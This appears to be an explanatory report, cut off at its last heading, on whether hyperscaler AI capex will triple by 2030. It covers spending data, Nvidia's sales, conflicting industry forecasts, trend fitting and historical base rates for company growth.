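# Forecasting Whether AI Hardware Investment Will Expand Far Beyond Current Chip Demand

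## What AI hardware spending buys and how large it is at the end of 2026

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised computers in data centres, and a small number of companies pay for most of them. Four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Microsoft, expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, chiefly on data centres and the chips inside them. They spent under $100 billion on such assets in 2020. Many investors, suppliers and AI researchers infer from this growth that a much larger build-out will follow. Record chip purchases support that inference, but how strongly depends on who is buying, where the buyers get their money, and how much of the spending is for AI.

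### From the user's payment to the chip factory

The AI industry's sales revenue comes from the people and firms that use AI, who pay either an AI lab or a software firm that has built a lab's model into its own product. AI labs, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), train leading AI models. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank of Italy, describes two main ways of charging. Customers pay a subscription per user or, if they are firms whose own programs send queries to the model, a price per million tokens, where a token is roughly a word of text.

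Computing and skilled staff are a lab's two largest costs. Several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their computing instead of owning large data centres. They rent from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest data centres, here Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. A customer can pay by the hour for each chip or sign a longer contract with a minimum spend.

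The roles overlap. Google and Meta train their own models in their own data centres, and Meta uses its data centres mainly for its own applications. Google also rents computing to a competitor, Anthropic, which is one of its largest cloud customers and has committed to using up to a million Google chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so part of the rent a lab pays can go back to one of its investors.

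The hyperscalers buy equipment with the rent and with the profits of their older businesses. The most expensive item is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia sells the best-known accelerators, called GPUs. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon and Microsoft also have their own designs. Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by firms such as TSMC in Taiwan. It buys memory from Micron and Asian producers, and relies on companies such as Dell and Supermicro to assemble the parts into servers. The data centre's owner must then add networking equipment, cooling, a building and a supply of electricity.

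Few firms compete at each hardware stage. A factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and Carpinelli and colleagues stress that the know-how to run one is as hard to copy as the factory itself. A sudden rise in hyperscaler demand can therefore raise prices before it raises the number of chips.

### Capex, depreciation, backlog and the gigawatt

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Companies often also count finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases.

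A company spreads the cost of capex over the years in which it expects to use the asset, rather than booking it all in the year it pays. The yearly charge is called depreciation. A server bought for $6 million with a useful life of six years lowers profit by $1 million a year. Useful lives vary widely within a single data centre. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet's management as saying that about 65 per cent of the company's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went into servers and networking equipment, and the other 35 per cent into data centres. In Alphabet's accounts, the servers and networking equipment generally last six years and the data centres seven to 40. Microsoft (2026) reported a similar split for April to June, with roughly two thirds going to short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the rest to long-lived ones.

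Of every $100 that Alphabet invests on this pattern, $65 buys equipment that adds about $11 a year to its depreciation expense. The remaining $35 adds less than $2 a year if the buildings last 20 years on average. The companies therefore deduct only a small part of their 2026 spending from that year's reported profits. The short life of servers also creates demand for replacements. Equipment bought in 2024 reaches the end of a six-year life in 2030, so some of that year's capex will replace old machines without increasing the number in use, although the new ones will be faster.

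Backlog is the value of sales under signed contracts that a supplier has not yet delivered or booked as revenue. Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. A backlog can take years to become revenue. When Microsoft reported a nearly identical backlog in July, it expected to book only about 30 per cent of it as revenue within twelve months.

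The industry often measures the size of a data centre by the electrical power it can draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity between April and June 2026. Deals are also stated in gigawatts. NVIDIA (2025) announced a partnership to install at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, and an initial gigawatt for Anthropic. But the amount of computation per watt keeps rising. In the same announcement, NVIDIA credited its Blackwell chips with ten times the output per megawatt of the previous generation. Forecasts in gigawatts, dollars and computing power can therefore give quite different growth rates for the same build-out.

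### The hyperscalers' capex from 2020 to 2026

The yearly totals below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*; the growth rates follow from them.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | – |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% |

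Spending rose eightfold in six years. It fell slightly in 2023, and nearly all of the rise came after that, with the growth rate increasing every year. The 2026 figure of $777 billion should be treated with some caution, because the year is not over and the figure is $37 billion above the top of the four companies' guidance (the forecasts they give investors). Vanguard's series shows the pattern of growth well, but the guidance is a better source for the 2026 total. Its midpoint, $730 billion, would still be about 75 per cent above Vanguard's total for 2025.

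The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, which was 84 per cent more than a year earlier and 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter. The next table shows each company's spending for the quarter and its full-year guidance as of January and the end of October.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 ($ billion) | Change in a year | 2026 guidance in January ($ billion) | 2026 guidance in October ($ billion) |
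|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +30% | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| All four | 210 | +84% | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The companies' own releases support these figures where the two overlap. Meta (2026) reported $34.91 billion for the quarter and narrowed its range for the year to $135–145 billion. Amazon (2026) reported that its twelve-month purchases of property and equipment had grown by $94.8 billion, and its cash-flow figures imply a total of about $211 billion. Three of the four had raised their guidance since January, and Microsoft's is also above the early estimate. Several already say they will spend more in 2027.

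Part of the increase comes from higher component prices, which can raise capex without adding machines. Amazon raised its spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the higher cost of memory chips as the main reason, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Microsoft also mentioned higher component prices when it reported its capex for April to June.

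Accounting also affects the totals. In July Microsoft began to spread long data-centre leases over 25 years instead of 15, which lowers the capex it reports each year. CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026) reports that the company's 2026 forecast dropped from $190 billion to $175 billion, though Microsoft said its spending plans had not changed. Microsoft later cut the forecast to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had expected. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* quotes Microsoft's head of investor relations on the delay. Amazon's $220 billion is a forecast of cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure includes finance leases, so subtracting one from the other does not give the amount left for the last quarter.

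Some of this capex has nothing to do with AI. Amazon is the clearest case, since it also runs shops, warehouses and a satellite business. Of the $78.7 billion it spent in the quarter, Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cloud spending is also mixed, because AWS, Microsoft and Google host websites and databases for ordinary companies. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that none of the three publishes a formal split between AI and conventional cloud revenue, and think conventional services probably still bring in more. Growth in capex is a better indicator of AI spending than its level. Amazon, for example, attributes its $94.8 billion increase primarily to AI. Treating the full $730 billion as AI hardware would therefore overstate the AI build-out, but treating the rise since 2023 as mostly AI would be roughly right.

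### What Nvidia's sales add

The accounts of NVIDIA, the largest seller, offer a check on the buyers' figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. A year earlier, the company reported revenue of $57.0 billion, including $51.2 billion from data centres, so its data-centre sales more than doubled. Revenue in the latest quarter was also more than half of the $215.9 billion that NVIDIA reported for its whole previous financial year, which ended in January 2026.

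Nvidia divides its data-centre customers into two groups. Hyperscale customers spent $60.1 billion, up 71 per cent in a year. The second group, which includes AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, spent $47.5 billion, up 195 per cent. Its share of Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from about 31 to 44 per cent, so the capex of four hyperscalers covers a shrinking part of the demand for accelerators. That capex misses less of the demand than these shares suggest, because hyperscalers also lease capacity that other companies have built.

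Comparing the $60.1 billion with the $210 billion of capex suggests that less than a third of the four companies' capex goes to Nvidia. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's quarter ends almost a month later and its hyperscale group may include other companies. The four companies spend the rest on chips of their own design, ordinary processors, memory, networks, buildings and power equipment, along with Amazon's warehouses and satellites.

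Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion, give or take 3 per cent, for the quarter ending in January 2027, excluding any sales of data-centre computing chips to China. That is 12 per cent more than in the previous quarter, but the new quarter has fourteen weeks instead of thirteen, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4 per cent.

### Why AI forecasters follow the spending

AI progress depends partly on computing power, or compute, which labs use to train models and to run experiments that help them find better training methods. If hardware spending slows, forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, may need to change.

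*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay gains in AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months, while the compute used in research and development also grew at a steady exponential rate.

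The argument has three steps. Let C be the compute used for training and A a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, so that the time horizon depends on the product A × C. Next, assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which themselves need compute; after a short adjustment, A then grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, both factors in A × C follow total compute, and the result is a simple rule:

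growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of total research compute

Here c is a constant that can be estimated because both trends were steady up to 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen while growth is slower.

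The evidence for the rule is reasonable but limited. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for such diminishing returns made the delays longer. Counting human researchers as well as compute as an input to better algorithms made little difference. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

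Much more depends on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster on existing hardware. If that happened, a slowdown in hardware would delay progress far less. The calendar dates are also based on the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. A faster trend would bring them forward, so the relation between the two growth rates is more useful than the dates.

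Compute can keep growing after capex stops growing. A company that spends the same sum every year still adds machines until it retires them as fast as it buys them, and each dollar buys more computation than it did the year before. But the growth rate of compute falls, and in this model that rate sets the pace of progress.

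## Turning a claim about a larger build-out into a question that can be settled

Published forecasts for 2030 run from about $1.2 trillion to $4 trillion a year. Much of the gap comes from whether forecasters count a few American companies or the whole world, and whether they include every data centre or only AI. Nobody can check the claim that the build-out will become "much larger" until it specifies the companies, measure, year and amount.

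### What the published forecasts count

The highest yearly figure comes from Nvidia, whose executives first stated it ambiguously. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (August 2025), the finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast $3 trillion to $4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. She did not say whether this was a yearly rate or a total. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, called the figure "fairly sensible for the next five years", which suggests a total. He also put the yearly capex of the four largest hyperscalers at $600 billion. Five years at that level come to $3 trillion, so a total of that size would have required no growth in that spending.

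By November, Nvidia's executives were presenting the same range as annual, industry-wide spending, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). This change made the claim several times larger. Kress repeated the annual version in May, in NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), and supported it with analysts' forecasts for 2027 and the spread of AI agents.

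Dell'Oro Group, a market-research firm, counts capex on data centres of all kinds worldwide. Fibre Systems' *Data centre capex to hit $1.7tn by 2030* reports the firm's January 2026 forecast. In July the firm replaced it with one nearly twice as high, announced in *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026). The firm attributes the change to higher guidance from the hyperscalers, higher projections of data-centre power capacity and higher commodity costs. It thinks the four largest American hyperscalers could account for about half of the total. It expects worldwide spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to its *Global Data Center Capex Projection Passes $1 Trillion*.

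In *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* (2025), the Swiss bank UBS counted only AI spending and forecast a worldwide total of $571 billion for 2026 and $1.3 trillion for 2030. The 2026 figure already looks too low, since the four hyperscalers alone expect to spend about $730 billion that year, most of it on AI.

McKinsey's *Data center demands* gives the largest number, $6.7 trillion, but this is the cumulative investment that AI and other data centres will need by 2030. Spread evenly over the six years from 2025 to 2030, it would be about $1.1 trillion a year, close to what Dell'Oro Group expects for 2026.

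TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, forecasts that nine companies will spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The nine are the four hyperscalers, Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In August, NVIDIA's *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gave a similar growth rate for the five largest hyperscalers, whose spending would rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

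The analyst consensus in Vanguard's chart rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until the end of the decade, with a slight dip in 2029. The chart does not name the companies it covers. Its 2026 total is closer to Nvidia's figure for five hyperscalers than to the guidance from four, so it may include a fifth.

The table divides each forecast by the 2026 figure that best matches it.

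| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 ($ billion) | Forecast ($ billion) | Multiple of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, May 2026 | AI infrastructure, world | about 1,000 | 3,000–4,000 in 2030 | about 3–4 |
| Dell'Oro Group, July 2026 | All data centres, world | over 1,000 | over 3,000 in 2030 | about 3 |
| UBS, November 2025 | AI capex, world | 571 | 1,300 in 2030 | 2.3 |
| Dell'Oro's January forecast, from Fibre Systems | All data centres, world | nearly 1,000 | 1,700 in 2030 | 1.7 |
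| Analyst consensus, from Vanguard | Hyperscalers, not named | 777 | 1,200 in 2030 | 1.5 |
| TrendForce, from EconoTimes | Nine companies | 957 | over 1,500 in 2027 | 1.6 in one year |
| Five largest hyperscalers, from NVIDIA | Five companies | nearly 800 | 1,300 in 2027 | 1.6 in one year |
| McKinsey | All data centres, world, cumulative | – | 6,700 up to 2030 | none |

The multiple for Nvidia's forecast is the roughest because it uses Dell'Oro's world total for all data centres as the base. A base that covered only AI would be smaller, which would make the multiple larger.

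Only Nvidia and Dell'Oro, in its July forecast, predict a threefold rise by 2030, and both are predicting worldwide spending. A half share of Dell'Oro's $3 trillion would put the four hyperscalers' spending at $1.5 trillion, about twice their guidance for 2026. That is much closer to the analysts' $1.2 trillion than the headline figures are. Even if worldwide spending reached $4 trillion, the top of Nvidia's range, a half share would be only 2.7 times the four companies' 2026 level. To triple their spending, they would have to account for about 55 per cent of a $4 trillion total or 73 per cent of a $3 trillion one.

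### Who profits when people believe the forecasts

Nvidia has the most to gain, since data centres bring in about 93 per cent of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. It also needs its suppliers to build factories years before the chips are sold. When Nvidia forecast its revenue a full year ahead for the first time, in August 2026, Huang said he wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to share one view because all of them were committing resources. A forecast used this way can help bring about the growth it predicts.

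The other forecasters have less to gain from their forecasts. Dell'Oro and TrendForce sell research to the industry, and a booming market brings them more customers. McKinsey advises companies on investments of this kind. UBS manages money for wealthy clients, and its note recommended that those with few AI shares buy more. Vanguard earns fees on all kinds of funds and gains little from any particular number. But many of the analysts whose estimates make up a consensus forecast work for banks and brokers that earn money when clients trade shares or raise capital.

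These interests do not make the forecasts wrong. A research firm also loses customers if it persuades them to build for demand that never comes. But most of the interests favour high numbers, and the forecasters draw on one another's inputs. Kress cited analysts' estimates of hyperscaler capex, and Dell'Oro raised its forecast partly because the hyperscalers had raised their guidance. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

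### How comparisons go wrong

In Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call, Kress described $600 billion as that year's investment by companies "from the cloud to enterprises", while Huang attributed the same sum to the four largest hyperscalers. Vanguard puts hyperscalers' 2025 total at $416 billion, which fits Kress's wider definition better. Anyone who used $600 billion as the hyperscalers' 2025 base would underestimate their growth since then.

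Data-centre capacity can triple without any growth in the rate of construction, because capacity is a stock and capex is a yearly flow. McKinsey expects demand for capacity to almost triple between 2025 and 2030. Builders could take capacity from 100 units to 300 in those five years by adding the same 40 units every year.

How much a build-out appears to grow also depends on whether you count dollars, gigawatts or computing power. Nvidia says its revenue per gigawatt of data centre has risen from roughly $18 billion with its Hopper chips to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with the new Vera Rubin systems. A customer who moved from Blackwell to Vera Rubin and tripled its spending on Nvidia's equipment would fill only about 1.9 times as many gigawatts. Its computing power would grow well over 10 times if the new systems came anywhere near the 30-fold gain in output per megawatt that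 Nvidia advertises.

Some of the growth in revenue comes from higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, but shipments to rise by only about 36 per cent. Revenue per server would then increase by about 40 per cent. Part of that increase pays for better machines, as buyers move to whole racks sold as single systems, and part pays for scarce components, above all memory. The pattern is similar across the whole server market, where revenue grew by 52 per cent and units by 15 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by EconoTimes. Dell's revenue from AI servers, by contrast, doubled in a year mainly because it sold more of them.

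The same spending can also be counted at several layers of the industry. Suppose a neocloud buys servers for $10 billion and a hyperscaler takes them on a finance lease. The sale is revenue for the equipment makers and capex for the neocloud, and the lease can also count as capex for the hyperscaler. Adding the two companies' capex would then give $20 billion for $10 billion of servers. This matters in practice because Nvidia reports that hyperscalers are buying capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. Timing also distorts the total. TrendForce attributes part of its higher outlook to advance payments that suppliers are asking for, so some 2027 spending may be for equipment that arrives later.

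### The working question

A question about the four hyperscalers avoids most of these problems, because they publish audited accounts and anyone can add up the figures. World totals are estimates by research firms that can revise both the forecast and the base. The question is:

*Will the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in calendar year 2030 be at least three times their combined capital expenditure in calendar year 2026?*

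The following rules settle the cases in which people might disagree:

- Capex means the measure that each company uses for its own guidance. Amazon's is cash spending, while Microsoft's includes finance leases. The sum mixes two measures, but it mixes them in the same way in both years.
- Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its calendar-year figure is the sum of four quarters.
- If a company changes its accounting and publishes a restated figure for 2026, the restated figure counts. Otherwise the original one stands.
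- If a company splits up, the capex of its parts still counts.
- All amounts are in current dollars, without adjustment for inflation. With general inflation of 3 per cent a year, a threefold rise in current dollars would be a rise of about 2.7 times in real terms.
- The companies' quarterly results and their annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission settle the answer. The last figures should arrive in early 2031.

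At $730 billion, the midpoint of current guidance, the threshold is $2.19 trillion. The companies will report their final 2026 figures in early 2027, and every $10 billion by which the total differs from that midpoint will move the threshold by $30 billion.

Because the definition is narrow, the answer could be no even if the world's build-out triples. Other buyers are growing faster, and Dell'Oro expects spending by neoclouds and AI labs to grow by nearly 60 per cent a year, which would increase it more than sixfold in four years. Computing power could also grow far more than threefold while capex only doubles, for the reasons given above. A no would therefore be evidence against a very large expansion by the four biggest buyers, but weaker evidence against rapid growth in the industry or in computing power.

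A multiple of 3 or more counts as a large expansion, 1.5 to 3 as moderate growth, 0.75 to 1.5 as a plateau, and below 0.75 as a contraction. Measured from its own base, the consensus that Vanguard charts is a multiple of almost exactly 1.5, the boundary between a plateau and moderate growth.

### The growth that each outcome requires

If capex reaches m times its 2026 level after four years, its average yearly growth is the fourth root of m, minus one. The last column of the table shows the growth still needed from 2027 to 2030 if the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027.

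| Multiple of 2026 | Capex in 2030 ($ trillion) | Yearly growth, 2026–2030 | Yearly growth after a $1 trillion 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.55 | −7% | −18% |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 11% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.46 | 19% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.19 | 32% | 30% |
| 5 | 3.65 | 50% | 54% |

A threefold rise would require much slower growth than the 75 per cent or so expected for 2026, but the companies would have to sustain it on a far larger base. If spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, growth of 30 per cent a year would bring it to $1.3 trillion in 2028, $1.69 trillion in 2029 and $2.19 trillion in 2030. The increase in 2030 alone would be about $500 billion, more than Vanguard's total for 2025.

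Good results in 2027 cannot settle whether spending will plateau or expand greatly, because the disagreement is mostly about 2028 to 2030. If the four companies matched the 60 per cent growth that TrendForce forecasts for the nine companies it covers, they would spend about $1.17 trillion in 2027. A large expansion would still require growth of 23 per cent a year for three more years, while the analysts in Vanguard's chart expect almost none in that period.

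### A companion question about a fall along the way

Companies could reach the same level of capex in 2030 by different paths. They could get to $1.2 trillion by growing about 13 per cent a year, or by spending $1.8 trillion in 2028, cutting to $1 trillion in 2029 and recovering a little. The answer to the working question is the same in both cases, but in the second, many suppliers and lenders would have planned for demand that disappeared. Capex could even fall sharply and still end in a large expansion. Spending $1.1 trillion in 2027, $800 billion in 2028, $1.35 trillion in 2029 and $2.2 trillion in 2030 would meet the threefold threshold, with no year of growth faster than 2026.

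The companion question is therefore whether the four companies' combined capex in 2027, 2028 or 2029 will be at least 25 per cent lower than in the previous calendar year. It can be settled using the same measure and sources.

A threshold of 25 per cent is high enough to exclude accounting changes and late deliveries. Microsoft's new treatment of leases, for example, lowered the four companies' 2026 total by only about 2 per cent. The threshold would also exclude the 3 per cent dip in 2023 and the fall of about 8 per cent that the analysts' consensus implies for 2029.

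## Extrapolating the trend and checking how earlier forecasts did

A threefold rise by 2030 requires growth of about 32 per cent a year, and the four hyperscalers' capex has recently grown more than twice as fast. Extending that trend to 2030 would therefore give more than a threefold rise, but the result depends heavily on which years are included, and large companies have rarely sustained such growth for long. However, analysts who expected the growth to slow have been wrong three years running.

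### Fitting a growth rate to quarterly capex

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every quarter follows an ever steeper curve, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. To estimate the growth rate, a forecaster takes the natural logarithm of capex in each quarter and finds the line that fits best:

ln(capex) = a + b × t

Here t counts the quarters and b is the slope of the line. The usual method, least squares, minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The yearly growth rate, over four quarters, is e^(4b) − 1.

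The table applies the first step to the four hyperscalers. Fitzgerald reports some of the quarterly totals, and the others follow from his growth rates. The four quarters of 2025 add to $416 billion, which matches the yearly total in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

| Quarter | Capex ($ billion) | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 77 | 4.34 |
| April–June 2025 | 97 | 4.57 |
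| July–September 2025 | 114 | 4.74 |
| October–December 2025 | 128 | 4.85 |
| January–March 2026 | 133 | 4.89 |
| April–June 2026 | 172 | 5.15 |
| July–September 2026 | 210 | 5.35 |

The best-fit line through all seven points has a slope of 0.154 per quarter, or 0.616 over four quarters. Since e^0.616 is 1.85, capex grew by about 85 per cent a year. Leaving out the last two quarters lowers the estimate by 12 percentage points, to 73 per cent, so it is safer to fit the line to a longer period.

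Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, fitted a line to twelve quarters of the companies' capital expenditure (capex), from April–June 2023 to January–March 2026, and found growth of about 70 per cent a year. It took the data from their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its total includes Oracle and counts only cash payments for property and equipment, not new finance leases, because it wanted to find when capex would overtake operating cash flow.

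Epoch AI started the fit at the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in early 2023. That is a sensible date for the start of the AI boom, but it falls during a pause in capital spending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent no more in 2023 than in 2022, according to Fitzgerald, and Amazon's capex fell by 20 per cent after falling by 9 per cent the year before. Because the fit starts at a low point, its trend includes the recovery from that pause.

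The next table uses Vanguard's yearly totals to show roughly how much this matters. It lists the average growth rate from different starting years to the $730 billion expected for 2026, then extends each rate to 2030.

| Starting year | Average yearly growth to 2026 | Capex in 2030 at that rate ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40% | 2.8 |
| 2021 | 41% | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 46% | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 68% | 5.8 |
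| 2024 | 74% | 6.7 |

The starting year changes the result by a factor of more than two, but even the slowest of these trends passes the $2.19 trillion needed for a threefold rise. Anyone who forecasts less than that has to assume that growth will fall below its average since 2020, a period that includes the pause.

Trends fitted to chip data are just as sensitive to the starting date. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. It saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Including 2023 in the fit would give a faster trend than the industry has sustained since.

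### What the trend implies for 2030

At 70 per cent growth a year, the four companies' capex would rise from $730 billion in 2026 to $1.24 trillion in 2027, $2.11 trillion in 2028, $3.59 trillion in 2029 and $6.10 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts $1 trillion of yearly AI capex at about 3 per cent of US output and almost 1 per cent of world output. If both economies grow by 5 per cent a year in current dollars, $6.1 trillion would be about 15 per cent of US output and nearly 5 per cent of world output in 2030. On the same assumptions, the four companies' capex would exceed total US output in about 2034 and total world output in 2037.

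Growth must therefore slow, but this arithmetic doesn't show when. At 70 per cent a year, capex would reach three times its 2026 level in a little over two years, so the answer to the working question would still be yes even if growth stopped completely in 2029. The $2.19 trillion figure is not obviously out of reach either. It would be about 1.7 per cent of world output in 2030, and UBS puts the big infrastructure booms of the past 150 years at 1.5 to 4.5 per cent.

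Other limits may constrain AI capex before world output does. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect five hyperscalers, including Oracle, to account for 52 per cent of all capex by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 30 per cent in 2025 and 13 per cent in 2020. The limit set by world output could also rise, since AI may speed up economic growth. Epoch AI thinks AI capex could keep more than doubling every year from about $1 trillion only if economic growth accelerated dramatically.

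### How often fast growth has lasted

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases, and it offers a starting point that does not depend on anyone's view of AI. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) calculated how fast American public companies of different sizes grew their sales over five-year periods between 1950 and 2024. They then compared the results with two forecasts from the AI industry.

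OpenAI had projected that its revenue would grow from about $13 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, or 73 per cent a year. No company grew that fast in any of the almost 3,700 five-year periods that began with sales of $10–15 billion. Oracle had forecast that its cloud business would grow 75 per cent a year, and no company with at least $5.6 billion in sales had ever grown that fast for five years.

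The probability can be above zero even when the count is zero. One common rule estimates it as 1/(N + 2) after N failures, which gives less than 0.03 per cent for 3,700 cases. This estimate implies too much certainty, because the periods overlap and the same company can appear many times. For instance, almost 18,900 periods in the group that began with $2–5 billion came from 2,229 companies.

A threefold rise in capex over four years, or about 32 per cent a year, would be far less extreme than either forecast but still unusual by this standard. Companies with initial sales of $8–12 billion grew by an average of 5.7 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points, so 32 per cent is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* lists seven American companies whose revenue grew from $10 billion to $100 billion within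 about a decade, at a median rate of about 30 per cent a year. The hyperscalers would have to increase capex at about that rate for four years, starting from $730 billion.

If capex tripled by 2030, its growth since 2020 would look even more unusual, averaging about 37 per cent a year. Chong (2022) cites an earlier study, co-written by Mauboussin, in which even 20 per cent a year for ten years was rare among large companies.

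Extreme growth is probably rarer for the capex of a whole sector than these rates for single companies suggest. Company sales include the effects of rivals taking customers from one another, which average out when several rivals are added together. Many of the fastest-growing companies also grew by buying others, as Morgan Stanley, Mauboussin's employer, noted in a follow-up, and a sector cannot increase its construction that way. But capex is easier to raise than sales, which depend on customers. A board can decide to double capex if the company has cash or can borrow, and it can also cut capex quickly.

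New technology also produces new growth records. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia more than doubled its revenue in two successive years from a base of about $28 billion, and it now sells more than $100 billion of equipment a quarter. You and Bye of Epoch AI find that revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing at least roughly as fast as it ever has at companies this large. The base rates are good evidence against four more years of 70 per cent growth, but much weaker evidence against 32 per cent, because the past cases differ so much from this one.

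### How AI labs can outgrow the total

Forecasts by AI labs can give an exaggerated impression of how fast the total build-out must grow, because a lab can expand for some years by taking a larger share of existing computing power.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same power. It estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips took three months to install after they were sold. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them and Anthropic probably just over a million. The five best-equipped developers, which also include xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the total. The rest went to other language models, cloud customers, and systems such as those that recommend social media posts. These estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta,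 which do not publish how much computing power their labs get.

OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the total and both rates continue. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

which doubles to 40 per cent in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent in a little under five. The shift would be hard on everyone else. In the first year all other users together could still expand 2.75-fold, but in the fifth they could expand by less than 30 per cent.

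A lab's plan to quadruple its computing power is weak evidence that the industry's total will quadruple, because the hyperscalers can meet part of that demand with machines they already own. In an analysis of chip ownership, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Once the labs are using most of the available computing power, they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling, they would then need capital spending to more than double each year, even with better chips. If money or construction cannot keep pace, the labs' growth will slow, possibly before 2030.

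### How past forecasts turned out

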